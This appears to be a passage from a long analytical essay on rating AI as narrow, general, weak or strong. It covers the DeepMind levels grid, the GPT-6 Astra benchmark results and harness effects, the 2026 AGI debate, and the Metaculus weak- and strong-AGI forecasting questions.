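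A system at the next level, Emerging, does at least as well as an unskilled person, so whether it is weak depends on the comparison. An Emerging system that answers questions about heart disease does much worse than a cardiologist but about as well as someone with no medical training. The chatbots of 2023 were weak general AI compared with experts, but someone who compared them with untrained adults could have called them strong on many of the same tasks.

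The grid has no row for AI systems that perform worse than an unskilled person. The chess program that loses to beginners is AI, so it isn't at level 0, but it isn't good enough for level 1. Ban's mouse-level general learner has no row either. This matters little for rating commercial chatbots, but the four categories cover these less capable systems, and anyone who wants to place them on the grid needs to add a row.

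Siri is at level 2 in the grid, although it came out as weak when compared with a competent human assistant. Morris and colleagues presumably had a smaller job in mind, such as answering simple spoken requests, and Siri may well match the median skilled adult at that. A narrow system's rating depends on how its field is defined, and most of the grid's examples have no stated field.

Chatbots appear in both columns, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks. If we judge a system's range before its performance, a chatbot belongs only in the general column. The narrow entry is better read as a rating of one of the chatbot's abilities.

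The grid's top cell requires less than the usual idea of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires a system to exceed people *greatly* in virtually every domain that matters. A system that narrowly beat the best human on most tasks and was mediocre at the rest would meet the literal rule for level 5. Morris and colleagues do expect such a system to do things no person can, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. They reason that anything that can do what humans fundamentally can't outperforms all humans by definition. That reasoning would also make a Geiger counter superhuman, and it is excluded from level 5 only because it isn't considered AI.

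### Autonomy has a scale of its own

Morris and colleagues use a separate scale to rate how much of the work a person leaves to the AI. For each level on that scale, they estimate how capable an AI has to be before people are likely to use it that way.

| Autonomy | Division of the work | Example | Likely once there is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the person does everything | sketching with a pencil | – |
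| 1: Tool | the person controls the task and hands over routine parts | checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | the AI does substantial work when asked | summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | both work as equals | training against a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads, with guidance from the person | research on protein folding | Expert AGI |
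| 5: Agent | the AI works alone | an autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

(Confusingly, "Expert" is level 3 for performance and level 4 for autonomy.)

A system's capability makes a level of autonomy possible, but designers and users still decide whether to adopt it. A chess program that beats everyone can serve as a training partner, and a teacher may want pupils to write an essay with no AI at all. Morris and colleagues expect that even when fully self-driving cars are common, learners and examiners will need cars that people drive themselves, some enthusiasts will prefer them, and people may need them in extreme weather, when sensors may fail. Autonomy should be rated separately from capability, because a model does not become less capable when its owner tells it to ask before spending money.

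A general system can serve as a consultant at a lower performance level than a narrow one can. Morris and colleagues attribute this to general systems' uneven abilities, since a system at level 1 overall may be at level 2 or 3 on a particular task.

Capability and autonomy aren't fully separate. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at autonomy level 5 acts as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. An AI that runs unsupervised and behaves badly is surely autonomous, but it doesn't fit that description of level 5. People may also give an AI more autonomy than its abilities justify, so the level of autonomy in use is poor evidence of capability.

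Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* also separates autonomy from generality, and adds efficacy and goal complexity as dimensions. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction, which makes it a property of the AI agent. Morris and colleagues use the term for an arrangement between a person and an AI, so the same model can be one user's consultant and another user's agent. Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as one of five dimensions, including learning and consistency over time. Under all three schemes, a very capable system can have little autonomy.

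### What a test for the levels would need

Assigning a general system to a level with confidence requires a test, and Morris and colleagues didn't propose one. They thought developing it was too complex for a single paper and should involve too wide a range of people. They said a test should cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity, as well as the ability to learn new skills, know when to ask for help, and understand what other people think. Some tasks would be so open-ended that people would have to judge the results. They lean towards also testing dangerous abilities, in isolation, though they worry that malicious developers could use a public test to improve those abilities.

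Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, the Google DeepMind researchers want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. A system that also passes the new tasks can count as general for practical purposes, even if it would fail some obscure test nobody has thought of. The researchers leave open whether the people in the comparison should have tools. For self-driving cars, they would rather compare the AI with drivers who have modern safety technology, because those are the drivers it would replace.

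The most direct follow-up came from Google DeepMind in March 2026, with Morris, Allan Dafoe and Legg again among the contributors. Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system on tasks for each of the ten mental faculties they list, give the same tasks to people, and plot where the system falls in the range of human results. The tasks should isolate one faculty at a time, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private so that developers can't train on them. An independent party should check the results. A poorly designed task can easily measure the wrong thing. For example, a test of historical knowledge measures searching instead of memory if the model may search the internet.

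This design changes two of the grid's rules. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with their broad sample of adults instead of with adults skilled at each task. They also write that lagging behind people in even one of the ten faculties would show that a system can't match the generality of human intelligence, so a system must now match people in every faculty rather than in most tasks. That settles part of what the grid left open, but nobody can convert the new profiles directly into the old levels.

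Burnell and colleagues haven't scored any real system either, and the three profiles they show are hypothetical. Hendrycks and colleagues, who use a rival set of ten abilities, did publish total scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues think that existing tests, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions such as planning.

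To fill those gaps, Burnell and colleagues invited the public to design tests in a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure, and its designers tried it on eight models. This skill is close to knowing when to ask for help, which Morris and colleagues wanted to test in 2023, but it is only a small part of one faculty.

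### Two scales with a single axis

Some writers rank AI on one scale without a separate measure of breadth. In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall uses Greek prefixes to name the levels. He calls AI below the human level hypohuman, AI that is crossing the human range diahuman, AI just above any individual epihuman, and AI far above that hyperhuman. Two more of his terms, parahuman for AI designed to work closely with people and allohuman for AI with an alien kind of mind, do not refer to levels of ability.

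Hall's scale has more detail above the human level than the grid, which stops at "better than 100% of humans". An epihuman AI is like a thousand very bright people working on one project, or one such person given a thousand times as long. It could do the work of a sizeable company. A hyperhuman AI is a thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated, and would be as productive as the whole human race. Hall expected software at the human level to run a thousand times faster after ten years of hardware progress. That requires speed to double every year. If it doubled every two years, the software would run only 32 times faster.

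But he had trouble classifying actual machines because he had no axis for breadth. He called most existing AI hypohuman, "Deep Blue to the contrary notwithstanding". He also avoided the phrase "human-equivalent", because AI was already better than people at chess but still worse at reading and writing. He therefore used "diahuman" mainly to name a phase in the history of AI and only secondarily to describe a particular system. The label works for history, but it doesn't distinguish a superb chess program from a mediocre assistant that attempts everything.

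Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's scale has five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Innovators can help with invention, and the highest level is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. These names mix several measures. "Chatbot" describes how people use a system, "reasoner" describes an ability, "agent" refers mostly to autonomy, and "organisation" refers to the amount and variety of work.

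AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries but can't hold a conversation, so it doesn't fit a single sequence, which suggests that systems pass through the levels in order. The scale also doesn't show how well a system does what its level requires. A program that books flights by itself and gets half of them wrong is an agent, so it would rank above a program that solves very hard mathematical problems but takes no actions. Morris and colleagues' separate scales would rate the booking program high on autonomy and low on performance, and the mathematical program low on autonomy and high on performance.

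## Uneven abilities and the frontier models of 2026

The leading models of 2026 can operate a computer without supervision and also solve very hard mathematical problems, so one system now does the work of both the booking program and the mathematical program. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient test of the four categories because OpenAI and outside testers published many of its results. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores for office work, programming, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, among other fields, which makes Astra a general system. Whether it is weak or strong depends on how well it performs across those fields.

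### A profile of GPT-6 Astra

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, the benchmark on which Epoch AI's teams of students and specialists averaged 19%. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's teams worked on different questions, so their average isn't a human baseline for Tier 4. But no group of people can score more than 100%, so the ratio of Astra's score to any group's is at least 0.976. Astra is therefore roughly par-human even compared with mathematicians who answer every question correctly. Astra also helped to find a proof, published by OpenAI, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous bound was 240.

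ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize counts actions as well as successes, because someone who understands a game needs fewer actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves.

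In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. These features affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. TNW also admitted that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

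People remember what they were thinking one move ago, so the adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing Astra with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

ARC-AGI-3 has two human baselines. The first is that about 500 test-takers could solve 100% of the games between them. The second is the median number of actions people took to complete each level, as calculated by ARC Prize. Astra, in the adapter, used fewer actions than the median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median excludes people who gave up, so this compares Astra with the typical successful player, a higher standard than the typical player.

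OSWorld 2.0 is much closer to office work. XLANG Lab and its collaborators introduced its 108 computer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), and they take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim back an expense by following a tutorial, using an old reimbursement website, finding the right amount among messy receipts and tracing the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent also has to ask the user about an inconsistency.

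The graders check an average of 27 points per task. A partial score gives credit for each point passed, while a binary score counts only tasks completed in full. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original tests, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI gives only a partial score for Astra, 72.6%, on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Astra can't have completed more than 72.6% of those tasks, because each completed task earns full credit, and it may have completed far fewer. If an agent had an independent 98% chance of passing each of 27 checks, its partial score would be 98%, but it would complete only 58% of tasks.

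OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, faster than people, but gives no human score to compare with the 72.6%.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | none on these questions |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | 100%, by many people between them |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | the same |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% partial score | a median time of about 1.6 hours for the full set |
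| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0% | 60% for the average test-taker; 100% for the panel |

Astra scored much lower on other tests in OpenAI's results, with 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam as more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, in which agents operate real software. A low score may simply mean that the test is hard, so these results don't establish that Astra is much better at mathematics than at office work. If skilled people would score 30% on AutomationBench, for example, Astra's score would be 1.38 times theirs. Uneven scores show that a model's abilities are uneven compared with people's only if people's scores don't vary across the tests in the same way.

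XLANG Lab and its collaborators provide better evidence of unevenness. They found that tasks that are easy for people are often still hard for agents. The agents they tested could click, type and write code well enough, but failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. The models tested are older than Astra, which OpenAI says asks more useful questions and adapts better when a task changes.

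### Weak or strong?

To put Astra in a category, we need ratios, and two of the three main tests lack a suitable human score. Suppose we borrow Epoch AI's 19% for FrontierMath, although people would probably do worse on Tier 4, and assume that skilled people would earn 90% of the credit on OSWorld 2.0. For ARC-AGI-3 we can use the group's 100%. Astra's ratios are then 5.14 for mathematics, 0.81 for computer use, and either 0.63 or 0.999 for the games. If we count 0.999 as par, the summary rules give these verdicts:

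| Summary rule | With the Standard harness | With the Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 2.19: strong | 2.31: strong |
| Most tasks reach par | one of three: weak | two of three: strong |
| Every task reaches par | weak | weak |

The mean is high only because of mathematics. Without it, the mean would be 0.72 or 0.90, depending on the harness, and Astra would be classed as weak either way. Under the "most tasks" rule, the same model falls into different categories with different harnesses.

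The "every task" verdict depends on the assumed human score of 90%. If skilled people would score only 70% on OSWorld 2.0, Astra would be at 1.04 there and would reach par on all three tests with the adapter. Measuring the human score could settle this with modest effort. At 1.6 hours each, all 108 tasks would take one person about 173 hours, or a little over a month of full-time work, though a proper baseline would need several people.

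Three tests can't represent general tasks. None of them covers learning a job over several months, teaching a child or calming an angry customer, and OpenAI chose which results to put on its launch page. The evidence supports the claim that Astra is par-human or better on some demanding cognitive tests, but nobody has shown that this holds for general tasks as a whole. Calling it strong general AI is therefore premature, and calling it weak general AI relies just as heavily on tests that nobody has given to people.

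### The dispute over AGI

OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought that AGI had arrived but didn't seem to want a definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term. Nvidia's Jensen Huang did have a definition in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever. Fortune (2026) noted that few researchers would accept this definition, since building such a company might not require the full range of human cognitive skills.

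A more careful argument had appeared in *Nature* in February, seven months before Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argued that a generally intelligent system needn't be perfect or master every field, because no person meets either standard. It also needn't be superintelligent, or work like a human brain, which is only one way to be intelligent.

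Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle, expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They concluded that the leading language models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

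Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story thought the definition shifted during the argument. Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, but called it an anthropocentric bias when critics replied that some of those tasks need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they slide from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". In terms of the four categories, Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models are general. Their case for strong general AI is weaker, because exam results and PhD-level problems are only a sample of "almost all cognitive tasks".

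Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. This may be a problem for a claim about intelligence, as Searle's Chinese room was, but it doesn't affect the definition of strong AI as performance on par with humans. A table that matched people at general tasks would be strong general AI by that definition, even if it had no intelligence.

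Maudlin also argued that we can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and in a machine, because we have background knowledge about people. This matters for measuring performance. Someone who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation and fill in a form, because these abilities usually go together in people. We can therefore credit a person with broad ability after seeing only a little of it. It is fair to ask for more evidence from a machine, because we have to test many more of a model's abilities until we know which of them go together.

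Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, had replied to the early claims in February with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) gives Capraro's summary of their main points. They argue that people who claim AGI has arrived substitute benchmark scores for robustness, generalisation and reliability, confuse those scores with the ability to handle novelty, and ignore that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 partly answers the point about novelty, because the games were designed to be unfamiliar, but not the point about reliability in ordinary work.

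In September, Marcus's first reaction to Astra was fairly positive, and he called it impressive. gleem quotes him in *On Progress Toward AGI* as saying that reports "suggest it is a genuine advance". He felt vindicated because the model built symbolic descriptions of the games, which he had long said AI would need. But when Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had offered no definition or evidence. He published ten requirements of his own and thought Astra met one or two of them, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

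The consultancy Forrester replied in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten looked more like requirements for superintelligence. It also pointed out that Marcus had helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which describes a well-educated adult. That definition would be a better test for strong general AI, and its ten abilities would show where Astra still falls short.

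ARC Prize was more cautious than the people who cited its benchmark. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and said it wasn't claiming Astra had reached that point. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't yet enough evidence, as TNW (2026) reports. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas real life is complicated and open-ended. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age (2026) that the benchmark measures one specific part of AGI, and that because AGI is general there will probably never be a single test for it.

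Ban had also denied, in early 2026, that the leading models were AGI. In his terms, they had general capability but narrow function, since they couldn't keep learning or cope with the unexpected. OSWorld 2.0 tests how agents handle some unexpected changes, such as an email that alters an expense claim halfway through a task. The agents that XLANG Lab and its collaborators tested spent less than 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing their own errors, which fits Ban's description. Astra's higher score suggests that newer models recover more often, although OpenAI doesn't give separate results for tasks that change partway through.

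### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject an assumption behind much of this dispute, that there is a human level for a system to reach. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a system may do well in some and badly in others. Combining these abilities into one number requires dividing them into types and deciding how much each type counts, and they think there is no objective way to do this. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible model will give it a very different score.

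This would be less of a problem if abilities rose together. In people they do to some extent, so an IQ test gives some information about abilities it doesn't test. AI systems have a different architecture and history, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, even within one field. They call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of humans, which is familiar only to us.

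Their argument builds on Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" AI, a system with at least one ability above the level of a normal human and some abilities below it. Schneider counts chatbots as savants. They are too broad to be narrow AI, but their superhuman abilities would have to be "dumbed down" before they could pass for a normal human. A savant system could therefore become superintelligent by losing its weaknesses, without ever resembling a person. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike machine to signal that superintelligence is near may be unprepared when it arrives.

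The path can miss the human profile even when there are only two abilities. Suppose a system's ratios are 1.7 and 0.3. With equal weights the average is 1, so the system has reached the human level, although it resembles people in neither ability. If the second ability counts four times as much as the first, the average is only 0.58. With further progress, the ratios might become 3 and 0.9 and then 4 and 2, far beyond people in both abilities, without ever both being near 1.

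Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single bizarre failure or brilliant success is weak evidence about a strange intelligence's other abilities. Critics treat errors no person would make, such as an image classifier mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, as proof that a system isn't really intelligent. Yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. The argument counts against both dismissing Astra because of a silly mistake and declaring it AGI because of its performance on ARC-AGI-3.

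Still, if one system is better than another at everything, it ranks higher whatever weight we give each ability. Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on every capability test for which OpenAI's launch page gives both results, so on those tests it is the more capable model. Compared with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Astra is ahead on FrontierMath Tier 4, with 97.6% against 87.8%, but behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, with 57.2% against 65.0%. Which of the two is better overall depends on how much we value each ability. Strangeness therefore makes only some rankings arbitrary, and a ranking against people becomes less arbitrary as a system's weaknesses disappear.

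### Dropping the term, or adding a profile

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose abandoning the scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They argue that all intelligences are narrow in some ways and general to some degree, with no sharp break between the two. They also think a system with some lasting weaknesses is much more likely than one that outperforms us at virtually everything.

Others would drop only the term "AGI". On the Effective Altruism Forum, Milan argued that the term is too poorly specified to be useful, because AI is already superhuman at many things and far below people at many others. Milan added that people who admit this often still predict when AGI will arrive. In the same exchange, Andrew Conner compared AGI with an "artificial general machine" that someone in the nineteenth century might have imagined. Machines now dig holes far better than people, wash dishes about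 as well, and can still barely sew clothes, so it would be pointless to ask when machines overtook people at mechanical tasks.

Huang himself has called AGI a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot (2026), although he has announced its arrival twice.

Conner's comparison is a good argument against a single date for AGI's arrival. But he conceded that it is meaningful to say that AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks, and sensible to plan for it, even if we may not notice the day when it becomes true. That statement defines a level of AI because it specifies a group of people, a standard and a share of tasks. Huang specified none of these when he claimed that AGI has arrived, and a new word would be just as uninformative if people used it in the same way.

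A level also needn't describe everything about a system. A driving licence certifies that someone meets a minimum standard in several skills, but it doesn't show whether they are better at parking or at motorway driving. The levels in Google DeepMind's grid are minimum standards of this kind.

Defining levels by minimums also answers part of the argument about progress. If the list of tasks and the required share of them are fixed, any system that meets the requirement for Expert also meets the one for Competent, because a system at the 90th percentile on a task is also above the 50th. Schneider is right that AI may become superintelligent without ever having a humanlike profile, but it would still have to reach the human minimum first or at the same moment.

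Even with this reply, someone still has to choose the tasks, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection is strongest on that point. A strict minimum can also be badly misleading. Under the "every task" rule, a system far better than every expert at 95% of tasks could still count as weak general AI, and anyone who took that label to mean the system couldn't do much would make the mistake Schneider warns about.

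Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both recommend publishing a profile alongside the level, which reduces this risk. For each group of tasks, the profile should give the system's score, the human score and the conditions under which both worked. Astra's profile would then list the two harnesses separately and give both a completion rate and a partial score for OSWorld 2.0. A law firm could look up the scores for legal work and ignore those for prime numbers, and someone who needed a single level could see which tasks had determined it.

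## Forecasting questions about weak and strong general AI

A profile helps someone choose a model, but a forecaster needs an event that will clearly have happened or not by a given date. Turning a level of AI into such an event means specifying what a system must do, who decides whether it has done it, and which date to record. The two best-known attempts are on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions into a community forecast. The median of that forecast is the date by which the community considers the event as likely as not to have happened.

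The first Metaculus question opened in January 2020, originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. It defined an AGI as any system that could pass four tests. Its later title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is more modest. The second question has harder tests and omits "weakly" from its title. Forecasters often call the two "weak AGI" and "strong AGI".

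### Four tests for a "weakly general" system

Metaculus described all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person:

1. The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with people and programs and try to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, with a silver medal for a program that could pass as human in typed conversation. No program ever won the medal and the contest no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent.
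2. It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "the sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the sofa. If we change "wide" to "narrow", "it" becomes the door. People score above 90% on such sets.
3. It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system sees only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, though any number of other mathematics problems.
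4. It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because the player has to make many correct moves before earning any points.

The third test isn't easy for a typical person, since by definition about three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile. A college-educated adult might score in the top quarter, but calling that result typical is generous.

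The limits on training make the last two tests much harder for a machine. A hundred hours of play is 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, and even MuZero's data-saving version used about nine times as many. Developers train language models on enormous collections of web pages, which probably contain more than nine SAT exams. To meet the SAT condition, a developer would have to find and remove most of these exams before training, and nobody has a commercial reason to do that.

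One "unified" system must pass all four tests. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or identify objects and report its progress while playing the game. Metaculus added that this requirement excludes a set of specialised programs merely joined together, and isn't a test of introspection.

The question is settled when somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would. If people disagree, the question's author, whom the site lists as Anthony (2020), votes together with two AI experts of his choice, and the majority decides. The answer is the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges only agree much later. A model already on sale could therefore later be judged the first weakly general AI.

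### Does only the Atari game remain?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, claimed that AI models had met every criterion except the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) lists the models he named: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 for the SAT.

These are three models, but the question requires one. This may not matter much in practice, because a newer model can probably do what its predecessors did, but that is an inference, and the rules require a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. Blockchain.News also describes the SAT result as roughly 75% accuracy, whereas the criterion is a score at the 75th percentile. Even a high score wouldn't show that the model had trained on fewer than ten exams. Mollick's claim is believable as a description of what models can do, but it doesn't establish that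 any system has met the first three criteria as written.

In the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market, one bettor gave the Atari test (Montezuma's Revenge) and the "unified system" requirement as reasons for betting "no".

Newer models may be able to pass the Montezuma's Revenge test. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in its better harness, and both challenges involve working out what the controls do. The ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, whereas Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps, but the criterion allows the "equivalent" of 100 hours, which seems to let a tester pause the game between frames. A language model has probably also read guides to the game, and the question limits only SAT exams in the training data, not game guides. Passing with the help of a remembered walkthrough would show less about learning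 than the question's author presumably intended.

So the question may stay open because nobody has run the test properly. OpenAI could in principle resolve it with a statement about the four criteria, but Greg Brockman's announcement of AGI doesn't count as one.

### A harder question, with a robot

The stronger question also requires a single unified system, but the tests only have to be "completable by at least some humans". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces its criteria.

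| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Conversation | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it |
| Robotics | assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |
| Knowledge | average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and others compiled |
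| Programming | solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a coding benchmark, counting only its first answer to each |

The knowledge test uses the mean score across 57 subjects, so strong subjects can make up for weak ones. A system that scored 95% in 53 subjects and guessed at random among the four options for each multiple-choice question in the other four subjects would average about 90.1% and pass.

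The conversation and model car criteria each require only one success. Suppose a robot can build the car on one attempt in twenty. If its developers try twenty times, they have a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰) and can publish just the best video. The robot would then satisfy the criterion, even though it is too unreliable for factory work.

The requirement to assemble a model car also makes this question stricter than definitions of AGI that leave out physical skills, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. A system that many writers would call AGI, because it matches people at everything they do at a desk, could still fail because it can't assemble the car.

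Neither question matches a category in the par-human reading. In the weak question, "weakly" indicates that passing four tests is modest evidence of generality. It can't mean below par, because a system that passes is at least par-human on each test. The stronger question has harder tests and adds physical manipulation, but it also has only four tests.

### Why the weak date moved back

The medians have moved a good deal, and not always in the same direction.

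| When forecasters gave these medians | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The March figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, and the latest ones come from Metaculus. At some point before 2026, the weak date was even earlier. The forecast was 18 October 2025 when the play-money market on weak AGI opened.

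Between August 2025 and July 2026, while models improved quickly, the weak date receded by sixteen months. That looks as if forecasters had lost confidence in AI, but a date forecast can move back simply because time passes. Let F(t) be the probability that the event happens by date t. If date s arrives and the event hasn't happened, the probability assigned to earlier dates has to go somewhere. A forecaster who learns nothing else should spread it over the remaining dates in proportion, and the new median m is then the date at which

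F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about 36% by late July 2026. If the event had not happened by then and the forecast was otherwise unchanged, the new median would be the date when the old forecast reached 68%, in the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, almost a year earlier. By this rough calculation, forecasters had become more optimistic, even though the median had moved later since August 2025.

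The calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because the question can still resolve to a past date and forecasters can leave some probability on those dates. But the stronger question supports the same explanation. In October 2025 its forecasters gave only a 25% chance of success before mid-October 2028, so they put hardly any probability on the next nine months, and over that time its median moved eight months earlier. A general loss of confidence would have made both medians later.

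Forecasters may also have realised that even once models were capable enough, somebody would still have to test them on an old Atari game. This would make the predicted date for weak general AI later without implying anything about AI's abilities, but the medians don't show how many forecasters reasoned this way.

By 26 October 2026, the forecast date for weak general AI had moved nearly a year earlier, and the date for strong general AI about two years earlier. Metaculus then gave a 25% chance that weak general AI had arrived by 23 September, about a month before. Some forecasters may have thought that an existing model, perhaps Astra, already qualified but had not yet been recognized. Others may not have updated their answers.

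The site's members also forecast how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, with a median of 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from separate questions can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered this one, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the order is odd if general AI is supposed to be a step towards superintelligence, though it makes more sense if forecasters expect AI to surpass people intellectually before it can assemble a model car.

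### Passing without being general

When the weak question opened, its four tests were proxies for a much wider range of abilities, but the rules don't prevent a developer from training a system on exactly those four. The unified clause would exclude four separate programs behind one menu. It wouldn't exclude a single network trained on Winograd schemas, SAT problems, small talk and one Atari game that could discuss all of them. That network would be much closer to Ban's artificial expert intelligence than to AGI.

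The danger that developers will train models specifically for the question's four tests seems small so far, because no major developer has shown any interest in passing them. A test is more informative when nobody trains for it, so a model that passed all four without such training would be better evidence of generality than one whose developers had announced the attempt.

Harder tests don't remove the problem. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, raises the concern that a rigid model might still count even if it can't create truly novel capabilities for itself. This is close to Ban's distinction between general capability and general function. None of the stronger question's tests requires the system to remember what happened last week or learn a job. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but there were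 only seven of them, and the outcome depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

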